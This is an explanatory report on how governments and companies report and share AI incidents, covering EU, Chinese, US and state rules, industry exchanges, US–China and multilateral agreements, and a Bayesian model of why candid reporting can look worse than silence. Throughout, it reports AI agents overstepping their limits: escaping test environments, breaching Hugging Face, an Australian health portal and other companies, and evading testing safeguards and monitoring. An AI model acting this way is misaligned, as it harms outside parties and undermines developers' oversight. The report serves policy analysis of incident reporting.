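| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Disputed | Only under a confidentiality agreement |
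| EU code of practice (companies that sign it) | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | As under the Act | No | Disputed | As under the Act |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures (since November 2025) | Harm to a network rated "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of over a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Provincial cyberspace office for most; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | No | Not treated separately | No provision |

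Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour deadline. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition the three states share. Shortening the deadline does not change which events must be reported.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. It is unclear whether the AI Act required this. The breach caused none of the harms on the Act's list, unless a court counts the intrusion itself as serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and one of the models in the breach was unreleased. The code of practice,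 which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it lists cyberattacks among the events that signatories should report.

Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. Reuters (December 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Of the five rules in the table, only the European ones are known to have brought an American developer's incident to a foreign authority. OpenAI notified the AI Office because it sells its models in Europe. The American government had no part in sending the notification, so it was evidence of OpenAI's willingness to report and not of how that government supervises its developers.

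China's measures require whoever runs the affected network to report the damage, whether the cause was a criminal, a power failure or an AI agent. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into someone else's system, the duty to report would therefore fall mainly on the owner of that system. Judging by the facts Hugging Face published, the breach would probably have fallen below the Chinese threshold as well. A separate 2021 rule forbids passing information about undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A record like OpenAI's, which centred on two unknown flaws, could not leave China in full until the makers had fixed them.

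Foreign governments have also learned of incidents involving American AI companies because they were the victims. One of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

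### The American federal process

No federal law clearly requires a developer to report that a model has escaped from a test. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. In October, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure. Hoefer reports that the task force then held its first formal meeting in mid-October, where it assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for laboratories to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

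The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day. Their central term is "control incident", an incident in which an AI system is the source, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. The Hugging Face case was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. A control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the developer, so the escape through OpenAI's own network would have counted before any agent reached Hugging Face.

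An event does not count as a control incident if an outsider is the main cause, for example by hiding instructions in text that the model reads. The task force is interested in a wider range of events, including jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A developer might therefore report different events to different offices in Washington.

The October practices cover near misses and events in training and testing, which the state laws mostly omit, but no company has to follow them. California's SB 53 could make them binding on developers that choose them. It lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt a regulation accepting a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules, provided that its standards are at least substantially equivalent and that it aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that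 then chose the federal route would violate California law if it failed to meet the federal standard.

The practices provide channels for reporting to the three agencies, and Hoefer mentions no foreign recipients. Because a defence official designed the process and an intelligence agency reads the reports, it may well collect fuller records than California does, but it also seems less likely to share them abroad.

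### Exchanges between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, runs an information exchange for them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the members agreed to share three types of information: flaws that could compromise safety or security, threats involving unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the firms had put the agreement into practice or how much they used it.

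These categories are better suited to sharing warnings than lessons. A member could tell the others about the flaw in the package-fetching service, or about a model's skill at finding such flaws, without describing how its own monitoring missed the escape. The other members are also its competitors. They might make good use of a warning, but they have no duty to tell any government what they learned.

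Within weeks of the breach, Hugging Face and others proposed a second exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which began on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published on 4 August, invited public comment on a draft by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, among others. Companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. Reviewers would examine each case, including the model, the monitoring and the human staff, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish advice that others could test. The proposal is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

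According to Cybersecurity Dive, the proposal would give members 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to legal and security limits. The preliminary report would be the most useful of these to a foreign government, which could read it without joining the exchange.

SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the alliance moved from Nvidia's leadership to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* describes the exchange as one of the alliance's expected results. The companies whose records matter most had also not joined the alliance in August. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI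 and Google among the companies that had not joined.

Governments could take part in SAFE only as "non-controlling observers", and the draft gives no role to any international public body. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot, objects to this in *Safe for Whom?*, published by CircleID. He once reported one of his own mistakes to NASA, and he thinks SAFE lacks an equivalent public body with no power to punish and no commercial interest. He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, and he thinks the OECD and the UN should ask for access to SAFE's combined findings.

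### Why public databases cannot show what a developer learned

Two large collections of AI incidents are public. The AI Incident Database, now run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports from members of the public, most of them news articles, and editors group them by event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find and classify incidents in the world's news. Both can show what kinds of harm the press reports and how this changes over time.

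Neither can show much about how a developer learns from incidents, because the press usually hears of an incident after the developer has found it, investigated it and decided what to say. A database built from news reports would start with Hugging Face's disclosure of its breach on 16 July. It would include the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May only if someone later reported it, which the investigators' limits made unlikely. OpenAI was also vague about its corrective action, saying in July that it had put infrastructure controls in place without saying which.

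Near misses rarely become news. If OpenAI's staff had noticed the models in the research network and shut them down, no outside company would have complained, and there would probably have been no article for the AI Incident Database to collect. The shutdown would have been much better evidence than the breach that OpenAI notices its failures, but the database would have no record of it. The database accepts events that nearly caused harm, but somebody outside the developer has to know about them first.

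Which incidents appear in a database also depends on how willing each company is to disclose them. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that the silence of Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies proved nothing. By the end of November, both Google and Meta had cases on the public record. Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Google disclosed this nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

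An incident may go unnoticed even when the company publishes it. According to a reader's comment beneath Accascina's article, an agent called ROME broke out of its training environment at the Chinese company Alibaba. The cloud firewall caught it, and the training team at first assumed it was an ordinary security breach. They traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's records against the training logs. Alibaba mentioned the incident briefly in a much longer technical paper, and the press did not pick it up for months. Alibaba's account, as described there, covers how the company detected the problem and what it initially got wrong, which is more useful evidence of safety culture than most of the headlines in either database.

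### Proposals to close the gaps

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, starts from the fact that the public learned of recent incidents through voluntary disclosures, outside research, government evaluators and the companies that agents had breached, and not through reporting laws. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

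1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe-harbour arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
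7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in California, and the fourth might have let Hugging Face learn who had attacked it five days sooner. The third, fifth and seventh matter more to a foreign reader. An independent investigator working from preserved data could have answered the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to ask, and a follow-up check would be evidence that the developer had made its promised changes. None of the seven concerns sharing reports with other governments.

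One reason companies want near misses to stay in voluntary channels is candour, which is also why SAFE's drafters chose to focus on learning and leave out blame and enforcement. Hoefer, who favours wider reporting, points out that a frank report may contain exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that must give its near-miss reports to a regulator will therefore write them with a lawyer.

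Another reason is volume, since developers run agents through an enormous number of tests and almost any odd action could have led to harm somewhere. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the aim as getting timely, actionable information to the right people. Most near misses call for competitors to change their test setups, and officials can do little with them. A regulator who received every near miss might overlook an important one.

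These are good arguments against sending every near miss to the police or an attorney general, but they are much weaker as a defence of the present arrangements. SAFE is a draft that the leading American developers had not joined, and nobody outside the Frontier Model Forum can tell how much information its members exchange. A state can also use more than one channel. In aviation, governments investigate serious incidents, while pilots report smaller mistakes to NASA in confidence. An AI rule could require reports when an agent leaves its test environment or reaches someone else's system, and leave less serious anomalies to the companies. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have been reportable under such a rule.

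### How many countries have reporting arrangements?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers the widest comparison so far. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. The project's leaders are Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge. The report uses public information to assess 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Brazil, on 22 indicators. For each indicator, it counts how many countries have "relatively stable arrangements".

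Only six of the 24 had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Sixteen had them for setting standards and 16 for monitoring risks. Fourteen had them for taking part in international bodies, twice as many as had them for sharing cases. The report recommends common reporting fields, near-miss sharing and specialist contact points in each country.

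The group judged each country's incident reporting on six things: an official channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, a way to pass information on, evidence that officials have handled particular incidents, and official responses to cases in the public databases. The first four concern whether an arrangement exists and the last two whether anyone uses it, so a country could do fairly well with a portal and a statute like California's even if developers had sent it nothing. France, Germany and Italy are all in the sample and rely on the EU AI Act, so that one law may explain why several countries did well.

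According to the paper, its results are not a ranking and should not be extended to countries outside the sample. It excludes military uses of AI. Its data stop at 31 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach but before the October practices in the United States and before the laws in New York and Illinois take effect.

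## What have governments agreed to tell each other about AI incidents?

Governments agreed or offered to tell one another about AI incidents four times in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. The United States and China agreed on an alert channel, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for shared reporting, Singapore proposed a pilot scheme, and a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any report passed through these arrangements by early December, so for now the main evidence for judging them is their wording.

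### The US–China alert channel

In Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it. According to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), three American agencies accused six Chinese firms on 8 September of stealing the output of American models to train their own, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

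Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who oversees China's economic policy, in New York to prepare for a summit. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Bessent did not explain how it would work. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the talks left out American chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

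Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), published that day by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, described the summit as having closed without a formal AI agreement. Within hours the White House announced one. The public has only a separate summary from each government, and the two differ slightly. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

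| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to use the new name, although the Chinese statement does not use it. But outside the White House, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing notice could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

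China's public commitment is about one sentence long. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) repeats that China and the United States will establish a channel for "AI-related incidents" but does not define these incidents or name the office that would handle them. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, but they did not explain which line an official should use for an incident involving a military AI system.

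Bessent gave the fullest account so far on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the two countries expect to set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models. They also expect to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that Bessent gave no start date and no details of how officials would handle an alert. He was due to accompany Trump to meet Xi in Shenzhen the week after the speech. It remains unconfirmed whether the channel was working by December.

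### What would trigger a notice, and who would send it

Bessent's two descriptions of the channel would cover different events. In September he spoke of incidents that could affect national security, whoever caused them, but in November he spoke of serious incidents involving the sender's own models. The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, might not have required a notice to Beijing under the September wording, since it threatened no obvious Chinese interest, but it probably would have under the November wording. If criminals used a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack American hospitals, that would plainly affect American security, but it is unclear whether Beijing would have to send a notice about a model it did not run and could not observe in use.

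Neither government has publicly named the office that would send or receive alerts. The Treasury negotiates for the United States. An executive order of 2 June also gave it, the National Security Agency and CISA the lead in a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But the White House task force assigned a defence official to design its own incident process. An American alert might therefore have to pass from the developer through two departments before reaching Beijing. In China, too, most network operators must report first to a provincial cyberspace office, which is outside He Lifeng's economic portfolio.

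A government also cannot send an alert about an incident it has not heard of. Anthropic took about four months to find the first false visa application, and OpenAI identified its models as the Hugging Face intruders only after the victim had gone public. In both cases, even a fully staffed line between Washington and Beijing could not have carried an alert until the company worked out what had happened. Lim and Kok list the lack of private-sector involvement among the proposal's gaps, and it may be the most serious one for sending alerts.

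Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contacts, an agreed way of classifying incidents, and procedures for emergency communication. He thinks the two countries can build it without trusting each other, provided they accept that they share some vulnerabilities. He thinks it would help most early in a crisis, when officials are trying to establish facts and intentions and could easily misjudge them.

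The Hugging Face case illustrates what he has in mind. For five days the company knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not know whose. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether the American government was behind the attack. A message that a company had lost control of a test could have calmed them. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so the recipient would want logs or other proof.

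Routine sharing could help here, because an official who had already read a dozen ordinary American reports of agents escaping from tests, each with its cause and fix, would find the next one easier to believe. The full title of Kelly and colleagues' paper makes a related point, that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

Experience with earlier hotlines is discouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told them that the mechanism could serve as a confidence-building measure and is easily achievable for both countries, but he questions whether they will use it effectively. He also expects companies on both sides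 to compete as hard as before.

### Why a warning contains little evidence of learning

An official who has to alert another government within hours of an incident can seldom give the root cause, and nobody can yet show that a corrective action works. In nuclear power, countries send warnings under the early-notification convention and share lessons through a separate database, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS).

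Reporting only serious incidents also limits what a reader can infer, because the record will contain no near misses and may be very short. Suppose that American developers have two serious incidents a year and Beijing receives a notice about each. After three years a Chinese official would have six notices about different companies and different kinds of failure, and could conclude very little about any one developer's habits. A year without notices would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean good safeguards, poor monitoring or a decision not to notify.

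A prompt notice does offer one piece of evidence on safety culture if it says when the incident began and when the developer noticed it, because the recipient can then work out how long the failure went unseen. A gap of two hours, unlike one of four months, would suggest that somebody was watching the logs. Bessent did not mention including either time in an alert.

The two governments could learn much more from the channel if each notice had to be followed by a second report, as a preliminary report follows an aircraft accident within 30 days. The second report could give the cause, the changes made since, and anything in the first notice that proved wrong. Corrections would be particularly useful, since a developer that revises its own early account shows some of the habits of a good safety culture. In their public statements, the two governments have promised alerts and an exchange of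 views, but not follow-up reports.

### Singapore's pilot for users' reports

Singapore's proposal comes closer to routine learning. On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a voluntary international pilot to collect serious AI failures met by governments, businesses and other users, including failures that did no harm. The pilot could also cover events too minor for existing reporting rules, which would include most of the near misses that California and the EU leave out. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) summarises his remarks, which the Prime Minister's Office published.

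Wong suggested that the participants proceed in this order:

1. Agree on categories of incident and on the details to record for each.
2. Look for secure ways to collect and exchange the reports.
3. Try the process out and identify practical problems.
4. Decide whether a broader arrangement would work.

Wong called the approach "practical and flexible". Small groups of interested countries could work on separate parts of it, and each could choose what to adopt. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) mentions "interested parties" as well as countries, so companies or research bodies might be able to join. Wong also said that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, which gives each participant a reason to withhold a report.

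He argued for the pilot on the grounds that most current information about the safety of frontier AI comes from the companies that build it, while the organisations that use it may see failures that the developers do not report. He pointed to aviation, where reviews of incidents and near misses have helped to improve safety standards. The comparison fits because NASA's reporting system depends on people who work with aircraft every day, such as pilots, controllers and mechanics, and hardly at all on the manufacturers. But a pilot who writes to NASA is usually admitting a mistake and gets some protection in return, whereas a hospital that reports a faulty AI system is describing somebody else's product. The hospital has less reason to fear punishment, though it may worry about its reputation or its contract with the supplier.

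Users' reports would mainly serve to check developers' claims. In a hypothetical example, users in the participating countries report 40 serious failures of one developer's models in a year, and the developer's own file includes 30 of them. The developer has then noticed and disclosed about three-quarters of the failures that users could see. A government with both sets of records still wouldn't know whether the developer missed the other ten or left them out, but it could ask about each one. A government with only the developer's file would not know to ask about them.

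The check would work only for failures that are visible from outside. If an agent escapes from a test and is caught inside the laboratory, no user can report it. Outsiders may also fail to recognise a model's work, as the State Department failed to do with the false visa applications. Users can be wrong about the cause, because many reach a model through another company's product, and the fault may lie in that product. The participants would need a way to send each report to the developer for a reply, much as investigators send a draft accident report to the country that built the aircraft.

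Singapore is a plausible sponsor because it hosts none of the leading frontier developers and so has no national record to defend. But governments that do host them need to show other governments how those developers behave, and Singapore's pilot would not do that by itself.

Finland and Norway replied in a joint statement that experts from interested countries would continue discussing how to improve AI safety and security. They set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

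### The Call for Control

Wong had already signed a broader appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders published on 21 September, a day after Bessent described the American proposal to China. The text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, opens with a reminder that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It then makes requests of companies, governments and members of the United Nations.

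The leaders mention incident reporting only when they ask governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They do not say who should share reports with whom, how soon, or what makes an incident serious. On a plain reading, the phrase excludes near misses. The leaders ask companies for safety protocols, mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, but not for incident reports. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and "enable verification", which might one day give someone the authority to check incident records.

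The original list has 22 signatories. They come from 20 countries, among them Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye, and also include the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent, although the text remained open to others. The signatories can share what they learn as victims, as customers or, in the EU's case, as a regulator, but most of the incidents inside leading laboratories happen in the United States and China.

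### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The French presidency (Élysée) published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published the same text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Unlike the Call for Control, this text covers companies as well as states. Signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and describe rapid alert systems as essential. In the next paragraph, however, they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". In a post about the meeting, Macron said he had obtained a commitment from everyone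 to better share alerts after serious incidents, which goes further than that wording.

The text is more ambitious in scope. The signatories want to share information on serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" (close to the term American agencies had adopted a few weeks earlier), and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase could include near misses, such as an agent caught leaving its test environment, if somebody judged the event material. Information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

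Other parts of the declaration go further than its passage on incidents. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, but they plan nothing similar for incident records. They also commit to offer confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. These channels could help a foreign reader, because an employee may know about a failure that the company left out of its record. The declaration does not specify whether a concern raised in one country would reach another country's government.

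The Dutch government lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six of those states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists ten companies, adding the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Dutch list is official and probably more reliable on the states.

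Both accounts report that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent took part in the discussion and described the planned channel with China the next day, so the American government may prefer to deal with incidents bilaterally. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore matter more than those of most of the states, since these companies could give records directly to London or Paris without waiting for Washington. Such a record would be evidence of the company's openness, but the American government would not be vouching for the record.

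CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The criticism applies especially to incident reporting, because a company could sign, share nothing for a year and still comply. But the loose wording may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to join nine governments that cannot regulate them in their home country. A vague text signed by the companies that have the incidents may lead to more records than a strict one they refuse to sign.

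### Incident sharing at the G7

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, took up the subject before any of these initiatives and has the advantage of including the United States. Its leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June and invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tanner and colleagues list incident sharing, supply chains and infrastructure as the three main AI topics apart from child safety. The leaders adopted nine declarations, and the AI commitments that Tanner and colleagues describe are about protecting children.

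The G7 also has a reporting framework, part of its Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies voluntarily publish answers to questions about how they manage AI risks. Officials updated it in May, alongside a meeting of digital ministers, but it does not appear in the leaders' texts from Évian. A company's answers might describe its procedure for handling incidents, but that is much weaker evidence of safety culture than an incident record, since a careless company can describe a good procedure as easily as a careful one.

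### How the arrangements compare

None of these arrangements is known to create a legal duty to report. The table shows what each would cover if its participants carried it out as announced. Only Singapore's pilot and the Paris Call clearly allow for near misses. Nobody has yet agreed to routinely share causes and corrective actions, which would provide most of the evidence of safety culture.

| Arrangement | Urgent or routine? | Near misses? | Who would read the reports? | Binding? | Would it yield evidence of safety culture? |
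|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel, agreed September 2026 | Urgent | Not in Bessent's description | The other government, through an office not yet named | Political commitment only | Very little, except perhaps how quickly a developer noticed an incident |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Not specified | No, only "serious safety incidents" | Not specified | No | Not as worded |
| Singapore's pilot, proposed October 2026 | Routine | Yes | Participating countries, and possibly other participants | No, voluntary throughout | Indirectly, by showing what developers' own records miss |
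| Paris Call, November 2026 | Both | Possibly, as "precursor signals" | Governments and companies | No | Some, if signatories choose to include causes and fixes |
| G7 discussions, June 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No | None so far |

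## Why can honest reporting look worse than silence?

A developer that reports its incidents candidly can look less safe than one that stays silent. This reporting paradox threatens every voluntary arrangement, including Singapore's proposed pilot and the Paris Call, because a company that is worse off for reporting can stop. Whether a foreign official is wrong to prefer the silent developer depends on how often careful and careless developers have incidents and how often each kind reports them.

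### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A foreign official thinks any given developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a year, a careful developer has an incident with probability 0.3 and a careless one with probability 0.6, and no developer has more than one. The disclosure rate, meaning the share of incidents that reaches an outside reader, is 60 per cent for careful developers and 10 per cent for careless ones, who hide some incidents and never notice others.

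Among 200 such developers, half of them careful, a typical year would look like this.

| | Careful | Careless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an incident and disclosed it | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Had an incident and disclosed nothing | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| Had no incident | 70 | 40 | 110 |

Suppose there are 100 careful and 100 careless developers, and an official assumes that they disclose everything. The official expects 30 of the careful developers and 60 of the careless ones to file a report in a year. If a developer files a report, the official puts the chance that it is careful at 30 in 90, or 33 per cent. If it files none, the official puts the chance at 70 in 110, or 64 per cent. The official therefore trusts a silent developer almost twice as much as one that reports honestly.

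An official who knows the disclosure rates concludes instead that a report is a better sign than silence. Of the 24 developers that report, 18 are careful, so a report raises the estimated chance that a developer is careful from 50 to 75 per cent. Of the 176 silent ones, 82 are careful, so silence lowers it slightly, to 47 per cent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general condition. The odds that a reporting developer is careful equal the starting odds, multiplied by the ratio of incident rates (careful to careless) and by the ratio of disclosure rates (careful to careless). Here that is 1 × 0.3/0.6 × 0.6/0.1, which comes to 3, or 75 per cent. A report therefore raises the official's estimate only if

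careful disclosure rate ÷ careless disclosure rate > careless incident rate ÷ careful incident rate.

In the example, the condition holds because 6 is greater than 2. It does not depend on the starting odds, so a report is good news even to a hostile official. An official who began at 10 per cent would move to 25 per cent.

Under this rule, a report can count against developers that are very good at preventing incidents. If careful developers had an incident with probability 0.06 instead of 0.3, the ratio of incident rates would be 10, and a report would lower the estimate to about 38 per cent even though careful developers were six times as candid. This is a reason to share near misses as well as serious accidents. Careful and careless developers probably both have plenty of near misses, so the ratio of their rates is closer to one, and a modest difference in candour can make a report raise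 the estimate.

The credit for reporting also depends on careless developers not copying the practice. The next table keeps careful developers' disclosure at 60 per cent of their incidents and increases the share that careless developers disclose.

| Careless disclosure rate | Chance of "careful" after a report | Chance of "careful" after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 47% |
| 20% | 60% | 48% |
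| 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% | 56% |

Once careless developers disclose 30 per cent of their incidents, an official learns nothing from a report about whether a developer is careful. How easily careless developers could reach that rate depends on why they were silent. A company that hides its incidents can start reporting them as soon as reports earn credit, but one that never notices them has to learn to look for them first, and by then it is less careless.

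A government could try to remove the problem by making disclosure compulsory. If every incident reached the official, the estimated chance that a developer is careful would be 33 per cent after a report and 64 per cent after silence. An official who assumed full disclosure would then be right. The counts would be more accurate and slightly more useful overall, since the official's estimate would average 55 per cent across the careful developers, against 52 per cent with the voluntary rates. But developers would get no credit for candour, because the law would require it.

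No law can make a company report an incident it has not noticed, so developers would still earn some credit for reporting even if it were mandatory. Suppose careful developers notice 80 per cent of their incidents and careless ones 20 per cent, and both must report whatever they notice. A report would then raise the estimated probability that a developer is careful to 67 per cent. It would be evidence that the developer had been watching its systems, which matters more to a foreign official than its willingness to report.

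### When silence should count as bad news

Economic theory suggests that honest reporting should not look worse than silence for long, because readers ought to distrust silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows a product's quality and may keep quiet about it but may not lie. His example is a box that could hold between 0 and 100 apples. If the box is labelled "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller foresees this and discloses the true number, even when it is low.

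Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Applied to incident records, the argument would start with six developers that had 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 incidents last year. A foreign official knows that each developer knows its own number and can prove it without effort or risk. If all six kept quiet, the official would assume the average, 2.5. The developers with 0, 1 and 2 therefore prove their numbers to look better. The official now knows that the silent ones had 3, 4 or 5, an average of 4, so the developer with 3 speaks up too. The developer with 4 follows, because the official would otherwise assume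 it had 4.5. Only the developer with 5 stays silent, and the official can infer its number.

AI developers do not behave like this, because their situation breaks several of the theory's assumptions. The most basic assumption is that sellers can prove their good news. A seller with many apples can open the box, but a developer that had few incidents cannot prove it by handing over records, because each record shows that one incident happened, not whether there were more. Milgrom acknowledges that his result assumes the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he does not explore the case where the buyer cannot.

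The reader also has to know that there was something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with none. In the worked example, 110 of the 176 silent developers had no incident, and the official cannot tell them from the 66 that did, so the estimate that any one of them is careful is 47 per cent. If the official could identify the 66, the estimate for each would fall to 18 per cent, since only 12 of them are careful.

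Disclosure may also harm the discloser, as it usually does an AI developer, whose record might help a competitor, an attacker or a plaintiff. Suppose that, for the six developers, publishing a number did as much damage to a developer's reputation as one additional incident. The developers with 0, 1 and 2 incidents would still gain by publishing. The developer with 3 would lose as much as it gained, so it would have no reason to publish. The official would then know only that a silent developer had 3, 4 or 5 incidents.

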